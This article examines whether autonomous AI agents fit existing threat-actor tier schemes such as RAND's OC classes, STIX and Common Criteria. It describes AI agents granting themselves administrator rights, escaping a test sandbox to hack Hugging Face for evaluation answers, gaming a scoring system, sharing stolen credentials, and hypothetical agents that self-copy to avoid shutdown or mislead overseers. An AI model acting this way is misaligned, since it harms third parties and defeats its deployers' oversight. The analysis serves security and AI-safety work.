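# Autonomous AI agents as a distinct threat actor category

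## What threat actor tiers measure

In computer security, a threat actor is the person or group that carries out an attack. Security specialists sort threat actors into tiers, from hobbyists up to the intelligence services of powerful states. Most tier schemes rank attackers by skill, staff, money and time. Companies use them to decide how much protection to buy, and defence ministries use them to decide which attackers they can keep out and which they can only hope to deter. Security specialists designed these schemes for human attackers. AI systems can now carry out many steps of an attack without a person, so assessors have to decide which tier such a system belongs in, or whether the tiers fit it.

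An agent is an AI model with tools and memory that chooses and carries out successive steps towards a goal. One running copy is an instance, and many instances working at once form a fleet. The operator, if there is one, is the person or group that launches the agent and sets its goal. Intrusions tend to pass through the same stages whoever is behind them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists, in order, the seven stages identified by the defence company Lockheed Martin: the attacker studies the target, prepares malicious code, delivers it, exploits a weakness to run it, installs a foothold, sets up remote control, and then pursues the objective, such as copying data.

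Whether the agent itself can be the threat actor is disputed. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, treats it as one but concedes that the label could suggest that software has human intentions.

### Why assessors pick a tier

No one can afford to defend against every possible attacker, so defenders have to specify which ones they are planning for. The US research organisation RAND (2024) built its scheme for this purpose, in a report on how AI companies can prevent the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. The scheme sorts attack operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each class with a security level. Security level 3, for example, is the protection a company needs against OC3 operations. Companies had mostly drawn up their threat models in private, and RAND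 wanted a shared list of attackers so that policymakers could see what a company's security measures would stop.

A risk model needs a fixed attacker too, since an estimate of the harm from AI misuse means little until the modeller specifies who is misusing the AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses OC3, a small crime syndicate of about ten people with about $1 million that rents ransomware from its makers. The syndicate has its own attack infrastructure but no initial access to the target, and its members may specialise in tasks such as tailoring malware or negotiating with victims. A tier can also serve as a threshold for the AI itself. The 2026 term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", or HACCA, covers only systems able to run whole campaigns at OC3 level or above.

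These uses have different requirements. RAND designed its classes for defenders, who have reason to assume a stronger attacker when in doubt and overspend a little. A modeller who makes the same assumption gets a wrong estimate. Someone who applies a threshold to an AI system needs the tier's boundary to be sharp, which matters much less to defenders and modellers.

### RAND's five classes of operation

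RAND published the definitions in 2024, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprinted them unchanged in a second RAND report in July 2026. Stripped of their examples, they come to this:

| Class | People | Duration | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No existing infrastructure; no access to the target |
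| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure; no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; no access. Insiders have far fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a variety of relevant professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
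| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades; the same state resources |

Each class is defined by comparison. OC3, for example, covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" what ten experienced professionals could do in several months on that budget. The headcount is a unit of measurement, and the wording doesn't require ten actual people. But the comparison does assume that skill, labour and money rise together, as they do in human organisations, where skilled people cost money and big jobs need a lot of them. From OC2 upwards, the staff grows tenfold at each step, while the budget grows a hundredfold, then tenfold, then a hundredfold again. An attacker with the budget of one class and the staff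 of another doesn't clearly belong in either. RAND expects such cases and advises picking the class that "best fits" the operation, then adjusting the defences where the attacker differs from it.

The classes apply to operations, not to the groups behind them. RAND calls the class titles intuitive examples and gives the definitions priority. A capable gang that spends a few weeks on a low-priority victim is running an OC2 operation, but if it puts ten people on one company for several months, that operation is OC3. Calling a group "OC3" is therefore shorthand at best, and calling a model "OC3" also omits how many instances are running, for how long, and on whose money.

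OC3 includes both disgruntled senior researchers and world-renowned criminal groups, although the two have almost nothing in common as attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat RAND's explanation that a robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment. At least in this class, then, the grouping depends more on how much defence costs than on what kind of attacker is involved.

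RAND also makes the classes cumulative, so each includes the capacities of all those below it. This is a safe simplification when the actors are organisations, because an intelligence service that can tamper with a supplier's hardware can also send a fraudulent email or find someone to do it.

#### Mass attacks and the missing rate

Attacking more targets doesn't raise an attacker's tier in this scheme. RAND puts experienced hackers who launch completely untargeted "spray and pray" attacks in OC1 with the hobbyists, and it lowers capable groups to OC2 when their attacks are untargeted or low in priority. This makes sense for RAND's purpose, because a company guarding a model needs to know how much effort one attacker will direct at it, and someone who spreads a week's work over ten thousand targets puts little effort into each.

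The classes therefore roughly track depth of skill, meaning the hardest target or step an attacker can manage in any number of tries, and the resources behind a single operation. They are poor measures of throughput, which is the number of targets or attempts an attacker handles in a given time. They are also poor measures of persistence, which is how long an operation continues unattended, including after errors, detection or the loss of instances. The duration column doesn't measure persistence because it records how long a team works on the job, with people on hand throughout to repair whatever breaks.

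The definitions give a rate only once, under OC4, where RAND notes that the top cyber-capable nations can execute such operations more than 100 times a year. This is consistent with a 2013 *Washington Post* report, cited by RAND, that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. But the rate describes the institutions and is not a criterion for OC4, so a state that could manage only five such operations a year would still be running OC4 operations.

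The scores that connect attackers to defences also apply only to a single operation. RAND interviewed 32 experts and drew on their judgements to score how feasible each of 38 attack methods would be for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with only commonplace security. A countermeasure generally first appears at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the method it blocks. Eight of the methods score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that moves its target from OC3 to OC5 has to deal with methods it could previously ignore. RAND cautions that where many attempts are likely, the chance that one of them succeeds is higher, but it doesn't estimate how much higher. That depends on how independent the attempts are. If each succeeds with probability p and they are fully independent, at least one of n succeeds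 with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 2% chance per attempt becomes about 87% over 100 attempts.

The scores are also less precise than a five-point scale suggests. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, whose operations often stay secret for years.

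The budget column can also mislead, because it covers spending on the specific operation and leaves out whatever the attacker built earlier. RAND points out that states develop tools once and use them many times, so one more attack costs them far less than the full price of the capability. A state operation with a small budget can still draw on extensive existing infrastructure and access, which is why these need a separate column.

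The 2026 report extended the scheme from model weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 specialists to evaluate the attacker classes and security levels for a May 2025 workshop. The report added attack methods specific to the theft of ideas, which brought the list to 44. It did not change the five attacker definitions, none of which mentions an AI system as the attacker.

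### Three other schemes

#### The Defense Science Board's six tiers

An older American scheme gives more weight to scale. *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a 2013 report by a Defense Science Board task force, sets out six tiers of attacker. The board advises the US Department of Defense. Tier I attackers run malicious code that other people wrote. Tier II attackers build their own tools to exploit publicly known weaknesses, and Tier III attackers look for unknown ones. Tier IV attackers are organised, well-funded teams, either criminal or state. Tier V attackers are states that plant weaknesses in commercial products, during manufacture or in the supply chain. Tier VI attackers are states that combine hacking with all their other military and intelligence means, including bribery and blackmail.

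The Board calls scale a major distinction between Tiers III and IV, where larger and better-organised teams appear, and again between Tiers V and VI. A Tier VI attacker has the "funding, people and equipment to conduct many such operations concurrently". This assumes that running many operations at once takes many people, and that only a large organisation can pay for them. If so, a high number of simultaneous operations is good evidence of a powerful attacker, but it stops being good evidence once an attacker can add workers by copying AI agents. The Board was thinking of long, complex operations at the top tier, so a thousand copies of a simple attack would not amount to Tier VI. Copying is a bigger problem for the boundary between Tiers III and IV, because the attacks there are ordinary intrusions over the internet.

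The Board also warns that strong attackers use the simplest method that will work and hide among the mass of low-tier activity. An observed technique therefore gives only a minimum for the attacker's tier. A low tier does not mean that an attacker can do little damage. The Defense Department's own red teams, staff who play the attacker in exercises, invariably got into its networks with Tier I and Tier II methods.

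The Board relied on deterrence against Tiers V and VI because it thought a full defence was impossible. It expected deterrence to keep working only because the few states at that level have much to lose, and because the United States was confident it could identify whoever launched an attack that threatened its existence. The Board was therefore making a second assumption about the attacker, a bigger one than the assumption about headcount.

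#### The seven levels of STIX

Security teams exchange descriptions of attackers in a common data format called Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX). OASIS Open's specification, *STIX v2.1* (2021), defines seven levels of attacker sophistication: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. It describes an attacker's resources separately, because a highly skilled attacker may have very little money while a barely competent one may have a crime ring's backing. RAND knowingly gave up that separation by combining everything into a single scale.

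STIX does not maintain the separation at its highest levels, though. The entries for expert, innovator and strategic repeat the Defense Science Board's wording for Tiers III, IV and V almost exactly, including "well-funded professionals working in teams" at the innovator level and "state actors" at the strategic level. Read literally, these definitions exclude a lone attacker from the top level, however skilled. The STIX list has no equivalent of the Board's Tier VI, where scale matters most.

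OASIS Open describes the lower levels partly by what a person at each level understands. Attackers at the minimal level often do not fully understand their own tools. Those at the intermediate level have the computer skills of an IT professional, and those at the advanced level have a background in software development and a solid grasp of defensive techniques. This assumes that skills occur together as they do in human careers, so that someone who can write attack tools also knows how to avoid getting caught. An analyst who sees one skill can then infer the rest, which is reasonable for people but has no particular justification for software.

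STIX has a separate list of roles, which lets an analyst distinguish who directed or funded an attack from who executed it. The role "agent" means a threat actor who executes attacks, either for itself or at someone else's direction, and has nothing to do with AI. Zhang regards all these fields as labels for sharing intelligence and doubts that they can serve as a graded scale for testing AI models, which seems right given how much the upper levels mix skill with money.

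#### Attack potential in Common Criteria

Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products, the evaluator starts with a weakness in a product and works out what an attacker would need to exploit it. *CEM:2022* (2022), the standard's handbook for evaluators, lists five factors to score: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment. The total gives the "attack potential" that the attack requires, graded from Basic through Enhanced-Basic and Moderate to High. A product that claims to resist attackers of Enhanced-Basic potential fails if an attacker with less than Moderate potential can break it.

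Jeremy O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure devices. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, gives the range of points for each factor:

| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (multiple experts) |
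| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (critical) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (multiple bespoke items) |

Time accounts for a third of the maximum 57 points and can add more than twice as much as expertise. This weighting is based on the assumption that months of expert work are scarce, so few people will mount an attack that needs them. Elapsed time is therefore used as a proxy for effort. If an attacker can divide the work among many instances, the calendar time shrinks and the score falls, even though the total effort stays the same or grows. A product could then lose its rating without having changed. O'Donoghue lists agentic AI as a "new topic" under the time needed to find a vulnerability, but offers no rule yet for scoring it.

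He also worries about repetition. The smartcard variant of the method scores the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of carrying it out, whereas the general method combines them. The distinction matters for connected devices that each hold their own secret key. Stealing one key breaks one device, and the loss stays small until someone finds an easy way to recover all the other keys. Adding up points for a single attack does not show how easily it can be repeated on other devices, much as RAND's classes do not separate one operation from a thousand.

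### How AI developers describe cyber attackers

Since September 2023, a number of AI developers have published frontier safety policies, which set out the dangerous abilities that would require the company to add safeguards to a model or hold it back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy. Many of the thresholds in these policies concern how much a model would help an attacker, so developers need to describe the attacker precisely for those thresholds to be precise.

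Zhang copied every description of an attacker from the twelve policies as they stood on 21 April 2026. For cyberattacks, five (Anthropic, Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI) gave none. The other seven vary a good deal. Amazon describes "a moderately skilled actor", such as a person with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. Google DeepMind refers to "well-resourced state actors" without further detail.

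Magic, a small developer of coding models, defines its attacker most specifically. Its July 2024 policy describes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who works for three months, spends $1 million on computing power, and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. This attacker already fits RAND's classes badly, because it has the staff of OC1 or OC2 but the duration and budget of OC3. It is also the only cyber attacker in Zhang's survey that spends its money on computing power rather than staff.

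One policy does use RAND's vocabulary. In it, Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with chemical or biological weapons are unlikely to pose a threat of theft at the level of "RAND OC3 groups". The phrase treats OC3 as a kind of group, a shorthand that RAND advises against in its definitions.

None of the cyber descriptions Zhang quotes has an autonomous agent as the attacker. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, comes closest. It mentions "agentic tool usage", but as something a person might do with a model, alongside prompt engineering and fine-tuning. Meta's policy uses human labour as its measure, describing work that would take expert teams a month or more. Autonomous attackers are absent partly because Zhang collected descriptions of people who misuse models, so a passage elsewhere in a policy about a model acting on its own would not appear in his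 table. The survey also does not cover policy revisions made after 21 April 2026, and it includes few of the companies that release their model weights publicly. DeepSeek and MiniMax, for instance, had published no comparable descriptions.

Zhang criticizes several policies for promising realistic tests while describing attackers in undefined terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". As an example, he notes that evaluators often report whether a model solves a task at least once in a set number of tries. Whether five or a hundred tries is realistic depends on how much time and money the imagined attacker has, and evaluators can't work that out from "well-resourced" alone. He proposes replacing the loose labels with a profile of six attributes.

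## Deciding who the actor is when an agent runs the attack

Before assigning a threat actor a profile or tier, an assessor has to decide whose skill and budget to enter. When an agent runs the attack, the candidates include the operator, the company that built or deployed the agent, and the agent itself. The choice depends mostly on what a person asked for and when that person stopped giving instructions.

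### Three ways an agent comes to attack someone

In a directed attack, a person tells the agent what to do at each step and checks the result before ordering the next one. The intent, money and access are the operator's, so the operator is the threat actor and the agent is equipment. Skill is harder to assign. A novice who keeps asking the agent what to try next may complete steps that no novice could manage alone, so the assessor should grade what the two achieve together. The best evidence of a directed attack is a prompt log in which the operator gives new instructions between steps, based on what has just happened. Without that log, an assessor has only weaker signs, such as pauses that match someone's working day.

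In a delegated attack, a person gives an agent a hostile goal and leaves it to work alone. The operator supplies the intent, at least at the level of the goal, and pays for the computing power. The agent supplies the labour and most of the skill, and may acquire more resources along the way, such as stolen passwords. An operator with no security training can delegate an attack, so the operator's background is a poor guide to how difficult a target the operation can handle. Typical evidence is an opening instruction to cause harm, followed by a long run without human input. Someone may also be waiting to collect the proceeds, for instance through a payment address or a server that receives the stolen data.

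In an unrequested attack, a person gives the agent a task other than attacking the victim, and the agent breaks into a system while trying to complete it. There is no hostile human intent to assess, and the task explains the choice of target better than any motive would. The agent supplies the skill, and its resources are whatever its deployer provided for the task, plus anything it acquires along the way. Those resources can include passwords and access inside the victim's own network, which puts the agent in much the same position as an insider. The instructions are again the decisive evidence, and the deployer holds them.

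The main practical difficulty is that delegated and unrequested attacks can leave identical traces on the victim's systems, since no person is typing in either case. The victim's investigators may be able to assess the skill and scale of an attack long before anyone knows whose intent was behind it. Until then, it is better to record the intent as unknown than to infer it from the attack's sophistication.

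A single operation can also belong to more than one of these types. If an operator sends an agent to attack one target and the agent also attacks a company the operator never meant to touch, the first attack is delegated and the second is unrequested.

### When a tool becomes an actor

The people who proposed the term HACCA describe such a system first as a new tool. Ordinary malware is a fixed program with a narrow job, whereas a HACCA could run a whole campaign, so states and criminals would have obvious reasons to want one. A HACCA would become a new threat actor only if its operators lost the ability to direct it, modify it or shut it down. On this view, even a highly autonomous agent that spends months on a delegated attack with nobody watching is still a tool, because its operator could step back in.

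An operator may lose control of an agent in three ways. The agent may pursue something other than what the operator wanted, an adversary may tamper with its instructions or memory, or interactions among many agents may have effects that nobody planned. Tampering differs from the other two because it can put someone else in control. If a rival state seizes the command channel and turns the agent on its owner, the agent has a new operator, whose intent and funding an assessor can grade in the usual way. The agent becomes an actor in its own right only if the rival can't control it either.

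An agent without an operator also needs more abilities than one with an operator. It has to set up its own servers, coordinate its copies, pay for computing power, avoid shutdown and adapt to new defences without human help. But an agent that rents its own servers may still have an operator. Every time an operator steps in, investigators gain something to trace, so a careful operator has reason to leave this work to the agent. The proposal treats loss of control over early HACCAs as unlikely, because such a system would have to sustain itself and resist shutdown attempts from several parties at once.

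A scenario published with the proposal illustrates how attribution could go wrong. In 2029, a prototype built for US intelligence escapes from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. Months later, Western researchers notice a skilled new attacker and assume it is the Chinese military, until Chinese researchers report intrusions at their own companies.

An assessor should record both the result of the control test and who asked for the attack, because the two differ often enough to matter. For example, an agent can attack a company without instructions from anyone, while its deployer can still stop it immediately by ending the run.

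### The Diamond Model applied to an uncontrolled agent

*Signals in the Noise*, published in June 2026 by a team at Arcadia Impact's AI governance programme, profiles only an agent that acts outside human direction. It leaves out directed and delegated attacks because the threat actor in those is human. It uses the Diamond Model, a 2013 framework that describes an intrusion by four linked features: the adversary, its capability, its infrastructure and its victim. The team chose the model because it starts from what analysts can observe, can be used when some details are unknown, and is already familiar to security staff. They believe nobody had formally applied such a framework to a non-human attacker before.

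The paper sets out two threat models, one for an agent that escapes and one for an agent that an institution has let in:

| Feature | Power-seeking agent | Institutional compromise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversary | A highly capable agent, perhaps with copies, that has escaped its developer and protects itself in order to reach some other goal | An agent that an institution deployed on purpose, and that exceeds its intended limits while pursuing its assigned targets |
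| Capability | Programming, planning and persuasive writing, all of which improve as the agent gains computing power | Authorised access, broad powers of decision and plausible explanations for its choices |
| Infrastructure | The developer's computers at first, then outside computing power and stored copies of the model | The institution's own systems |
| Victim | The developer, then cloud providers and the public, with no particular victim in mind | The institution, then everyone who depends on it |

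In the power-seeking example, an agent inside an AI laboratory obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate and copies itself to outside servers before an evaluation that might lead to its shutdown. The paper estimates that a highly active agent might generate five million tokens (word fragments) a day for about $75, so running costs would not be much of an obstacle. One instance could therefore need very little of the staff and money that a tier scheme counts, although a fleet would multiply those needs.

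The example of institutional compromise is a logistics agent at a defence ministry that reroutes supplies to meet efficiency targets, gives explanations that satisfy its overseers, and over six months leaves forward positions short of supplies. The paper describes this as the nearer risk because it requires no ability that current systems lack. There is a small precedent from December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was assigned a routine bug fix and deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The fault was expensive, but nobody broke into anything, so there is little for a scheme that ranks attackers to assess.

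The paper also cites 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found in more than 183,000 published chatbot transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. Users chose which transcripts to publish, so the count can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is, and misbehaviour in a conversation is very different from an intrusion.

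#### Where the model breaks down

The paper identifies three weak points for the power-seeking agent. First, analysts usually trace human attackers through their associates and communications, which an escaped agent would not have. It does have a lineage, the laboratory that built it and the decisions that shaped it, but this becomes harder to establish as the agent moves onto its own infrastructure. Second, analysts infer human intent from ideology or motive, but an agent's goals come from training and may not be visible. Third, an agent could acquire in hours what a human campaign takes weeks or months to gather.

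Institutional compromise is much harder to fit to the Diamond Model. The institution let the agent in, so there is no intrusion, and there may never be a single incident to investigate. The analyst has to judge whether the agent's decisions still serve the institution, which is more a matter of opinion than of technical evidence. The victim and the operator are also the same organisation, and the agent runs on that organisation's systems, so three of the model's four features refer to the same organisation. That leaves little for the model to describe, because it was built to show how an attacker reaches a victim.

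When the paper appeared on 23 June 2026, no real incident had confirmed either threat model. But experiments had produced smaller examples of agents attacking their own deployer, and a much larger case became known within a month.

### Attacks that start from ordinary tasks

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models for their developers, built a network for a fictional firm and gave ordinary office work to agents based on commercially available models. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, which describes the experiments, calls an agent an attack vector if an outsider hijacks it and a threat actor if it attacks its owner without direction from anyone. This definition of a threat actor is much less demanding than the one for HACCAs, since it includes agents that their owners can still switch off.

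In one experiment, a user asked for the name of the next chief executive, which appeared only in a restricted document. A lead agent passed the request to an analyst agent, which reported having no access. The lead agent had standing instructions not to take no for an answer and to have its subordinates work around obstacles creatively. It ordered the analyst to exploit any vulnerability it could find. The analyst found a flaw in the document system, gave itself administrator rights and returned the answer. No person had mentioned hacking, and the instructions did not mention security.

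This attack was unrequested, but anyone who saw only the analyst agent's log would mistake it for a directed one, because the log shows a superior demanding exploits step by step. Instructions between the steps are evidence of a human director only if a human wrote them.

A second experiment is less clear-cut than Irregular suggests. An agent managing a backup server tried to get round the malware protection to complete a download, and in one run it succeeded. Irregular stresses that nobody told the agent to disable any defences, but the download request came from an attacker who had entered the firm's chat system and wanted malware on the server. That makes this closer to a delegated attack, or to what Irregular itself calls an attack vector. The agent was also likely to refuse once it saw the security warning.

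Both sets of instructions used forceful phrases about urgency and not accepting errors. Irregular replies that developers often write such phrases because they make agents more successful at their tasks. The experiments therefore make unrequested attacks plausible in real companies, particularly where an agent can run any command and the internal systems are weak. They were not designed to estimate how often such attacks occur.

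### Who launched the agents that broke into Hugging Face

*Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July by Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets, reported an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had driven "end to end". The company's staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They could tell how the intruder had moved through their systems, but not who had sent it. They considered that the agent might have used either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without restrictions. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted on 20 July that the company had still not publicly attributed the attack.

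The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well models can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the tests, so no outsider had bypassed their rules. The agents escaped the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the exercises, and broke in to get them.

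Evidence from OpenAI linked the attack to the company's own agents. On 17 July, according to OpenAI's later technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI's security staff to their own agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its response. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its investigation. The two companies had to compare records because nothing in the style of the attack identified the operator.

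By 27 July the victim, Hugging Face, had also changed its description, titling its account *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Three outside researchers, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then examined the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI's offices. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also attributes the multi-day hack to OpenAI's agents, so there is no serious doubt that OpenAI launched them.

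#### Whose attack it was

OpenAI describes the agents' actions as unintended, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) states that no human directed the attack. Both descriptions are accurate about the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had named as a target. But the agents did not start hacking during an unrelated task. OpenAI's evaluation prompted the models to carry out advanced exploitation against practice targets, and the agents extended those attacks to Hugging Face.

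People also had chances to intervene. OpenAI's report acknowledges that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were misusing an internal software store. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The company took the compromised store offline on 5 July and resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. Agents began reaching the internet on 8 July. If an assessor recorded "no operator" because nobody gave the order, the record would omit these chances to intervene.

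The agents do not qualify as a new actor under the control test. They evaded their restrictions for days, but OpenAI could end the evaluations once it understood what was happening, and by 23 July it had shut down all workloads that used the research model's family. In Diamond Model terms, the agents' methods resembled those of the power-seeking agent, but they lacked its motive. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the outside investigation, reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats. A narrow goal of passing the evaluation explains this behaviour without any drive to survive or gather resources. The agents also chose their victim because they expected to find the answers there, rather than opportunistically.

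The paper also predicted, less accurately, that an uncontrolled agent would have no associates or communications for analysts to trace. OpenAI's agents left notes for one another in the internal software store, and these grew into an improvised message board where they shared credentials and tools. Responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for it. For an investigator's purposes, this was a communications network, and it existed because there were so many agents. Greenblatt puts the number at about 1,200, each in its own sandbox.

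The actor could be a single agent instance or the whole fleet. One instance of an unreleased research model carried out the main chain of the break-in, while other instances, some of them running the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced parts of it or reused what others had posted. On 19 July, in a separate run, agents from another internal model used key material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software store. An assessor who treats the single instance as the actor can fairly measure its depth of skill but misses most of the activity. Treating the fleet as the actor accounts for the sharing between agents, but the fleet had no leader, no fixed membership and no common assignment beyond similar test exercises.

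Whichever unit the assessor chooses, the grade applies to the system as OpenAI configured it. The GPT-5.6 agents ran without the safeguards of the commercial version, and the research model was never meant for release. OpenAI's total wealth is a misleading measure of resources, because the company devoted none of it to attacking Hugging Face. The relevant resources are the computing power the evaluations used and the credentials the agents collected.

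#### A duplicate report and an open case

TechRadar's August 2026 article *When the attacker has no human left to catch* almost certainly describes the July intrusion at Hugging Face, not a further incident. In it, Richard Werner of the security company Trend Micro discusses "this month's intrusion" into a major AI infrastructure platform, without naming the victim or the company whose agent was responsible. He describes a malicious dataset as the way in, a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, an origin in a company's internal test and a victim whose forensic work ran into the safety filters of commercial models. These details all match the Hugging Face intrusion, so OpenAI almost certainly launched the agent he describes. Treating the article as a separate case would count the same evidence for autonomous attackers twice, when there are very few cases.

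The Spanish case is still unresolved. *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 17 September that an agent had scanned a company for weaknesses and then accessed files and data, and that an investigation was under way. The word "autonomous" describes how the agent worked, but it doesn't establish whether a criminal delegated the attack, a security tester lost track of a tool, or an agent strayed from an unrelated task. Hugging Face's attacker was also unknown when the company first described it, and five days later turned out to be an AI developer that was also a Hugging Face customer. Datasets should leave the operator blank until investigators identify it.

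### Whether software can be an actor

Some security specialists object to calling the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, says in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that it had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but does not use it to suggest that the model had formed malicious goals. He adds that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. The two agree about what happened but disagree about whether an instruction covers only the goal, as Woodward treats it, or also the limits that any reasonable person would have understood, as Hobbhahn does.

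*Signals in the Noise* concedes part of the objection. It cites critics who compare the mental language in AI safety research to 1970s research that credited apes with more linguistic ability than the evidence supported. It argues that "threat actor" provides a structured vocabulary for sorting evidence without making any claim about machine agency. This seems right for an analyst's working notes. Logs, credentials and victims have to be filed under some heading, and "OpenAI's evaluation agents" is more useful than "OpenAI" or "unknown".

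The defence is weaker once the analyst fills in the profile. The paper's entry for the power-seeking agent attributes a goal of self-preservation to it, a substantive claim that would change how a defender expects the agent to behave. It is safer to record the task the agent received and the conduct investigators observed, and to add a goal only where the agent's logged reasoning or repeated behaviour supports one.

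Responsibility is the more serious problem, because people outside security will act on the label. Werner accepts that the agent acted on its own but does not think this changes who is responsible. He argues that a company that builds an autonomous system, tests it with reduced constraints and fails to contain it has made three decisions and is accountable for each. Deterrence also depends on holding the deployer responsible, because an agent, unlike its deployer, has nothing that a court or government could threaten.

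Calling the agent an actor is compatible with all this as long as the record can list more than one party. STIX roles already allow for a director and an executor. An unrequested attack has no director, so the record also needs an entry for the organisation that deployed the agent and was supposed to contain it.

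## Placing an agent in the existing human tiers

After recording who launched an agent and what they asked for, an assessor still has to assign the operation a tier. RAND's five classes are the natural starting point because other work on AI risk already uses them. But an assessor can place a large fleet of agents anywhere from OC1 to OC5, depending on which part of the definition they use.

### One fleet in several tiers

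An operator could run 1,000 instances of an agent day and night. Each instance would take an address from a long list, spend an hour trying a few simple, widely known attacks, record the result and move to the next address. The operator would have no prior access to any of the targets and wouldn't care which ones were compromised.

This fleet belongs in OC1 based on its methods, since RAND puts "spray and pray" attacks in that tier. An assessor who regards the fleet as a capable group could place it in OC2 at most.

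Labour gives a very different answer. Count one instance-hour as one staff hour, and 160 hours as a staff month. RAND states most durations loosely ("several months", "years"), so the calculation needs a few assumptions:

| Class | Assumed staff and time | Staff hours | Time the fleet needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One person, five eight-hour days | 40 | 2.4 minutes |
| OC2 | One person, one month | 160 | 9.6 minutes |
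| OC3 | Ten people, three months | 4,800 | 4.8 hours |
| OC4 | 100 people, one year | 192,000 | 8 days |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, three years | 5.76 million | 240 days |

The fleet matches the labour of an OC3 operation within hours of starting and that of an OC4 operation within eight days. After 240 days it has put in as many hours as an OC5 operation, but its attacks are still as simple as they were on the first day.

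Part of the contradiction arises because RAND's definitions measure effort on "the specific operation" without specifying where one operation ends. In eight days the fleet spends an hour on each of 192,000 targets. That matches OC4's labour if it counts as a single operation, but if each target is a separate operation, each involves one staff hour, a fortieth of the OC1 figure. A company planning its own defences should count only the hour spent attacking it, but a national agency that has to help all the victims has more reason to count the whole campaign.

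### Why instance-hours are not staff hours

Treating an hour of an agent's work as equal to an hour of a human professional's has some support. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. They scored each finding for technical difficulty and severity, and limited the comparison to about ten hours of work. One version of their own agent, ARTEMIS, outscored nine of the ten professionals. On that job, the agent achieved at least as much per hour as most of the professionals, although neither side faced real resistance because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

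Adding up an agent's hours can mislead an assessor, because more hours at one level of skill don't amount to a higher level. Two versions of ARTEMIS ran for the same length of time and submitted 11 findings each, but the version that used a mix of models scored 95.2 points and the version that used only GPT-5 scored 53.2. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the strength of the models. Among the human participants, active hours also did not correlate with success.

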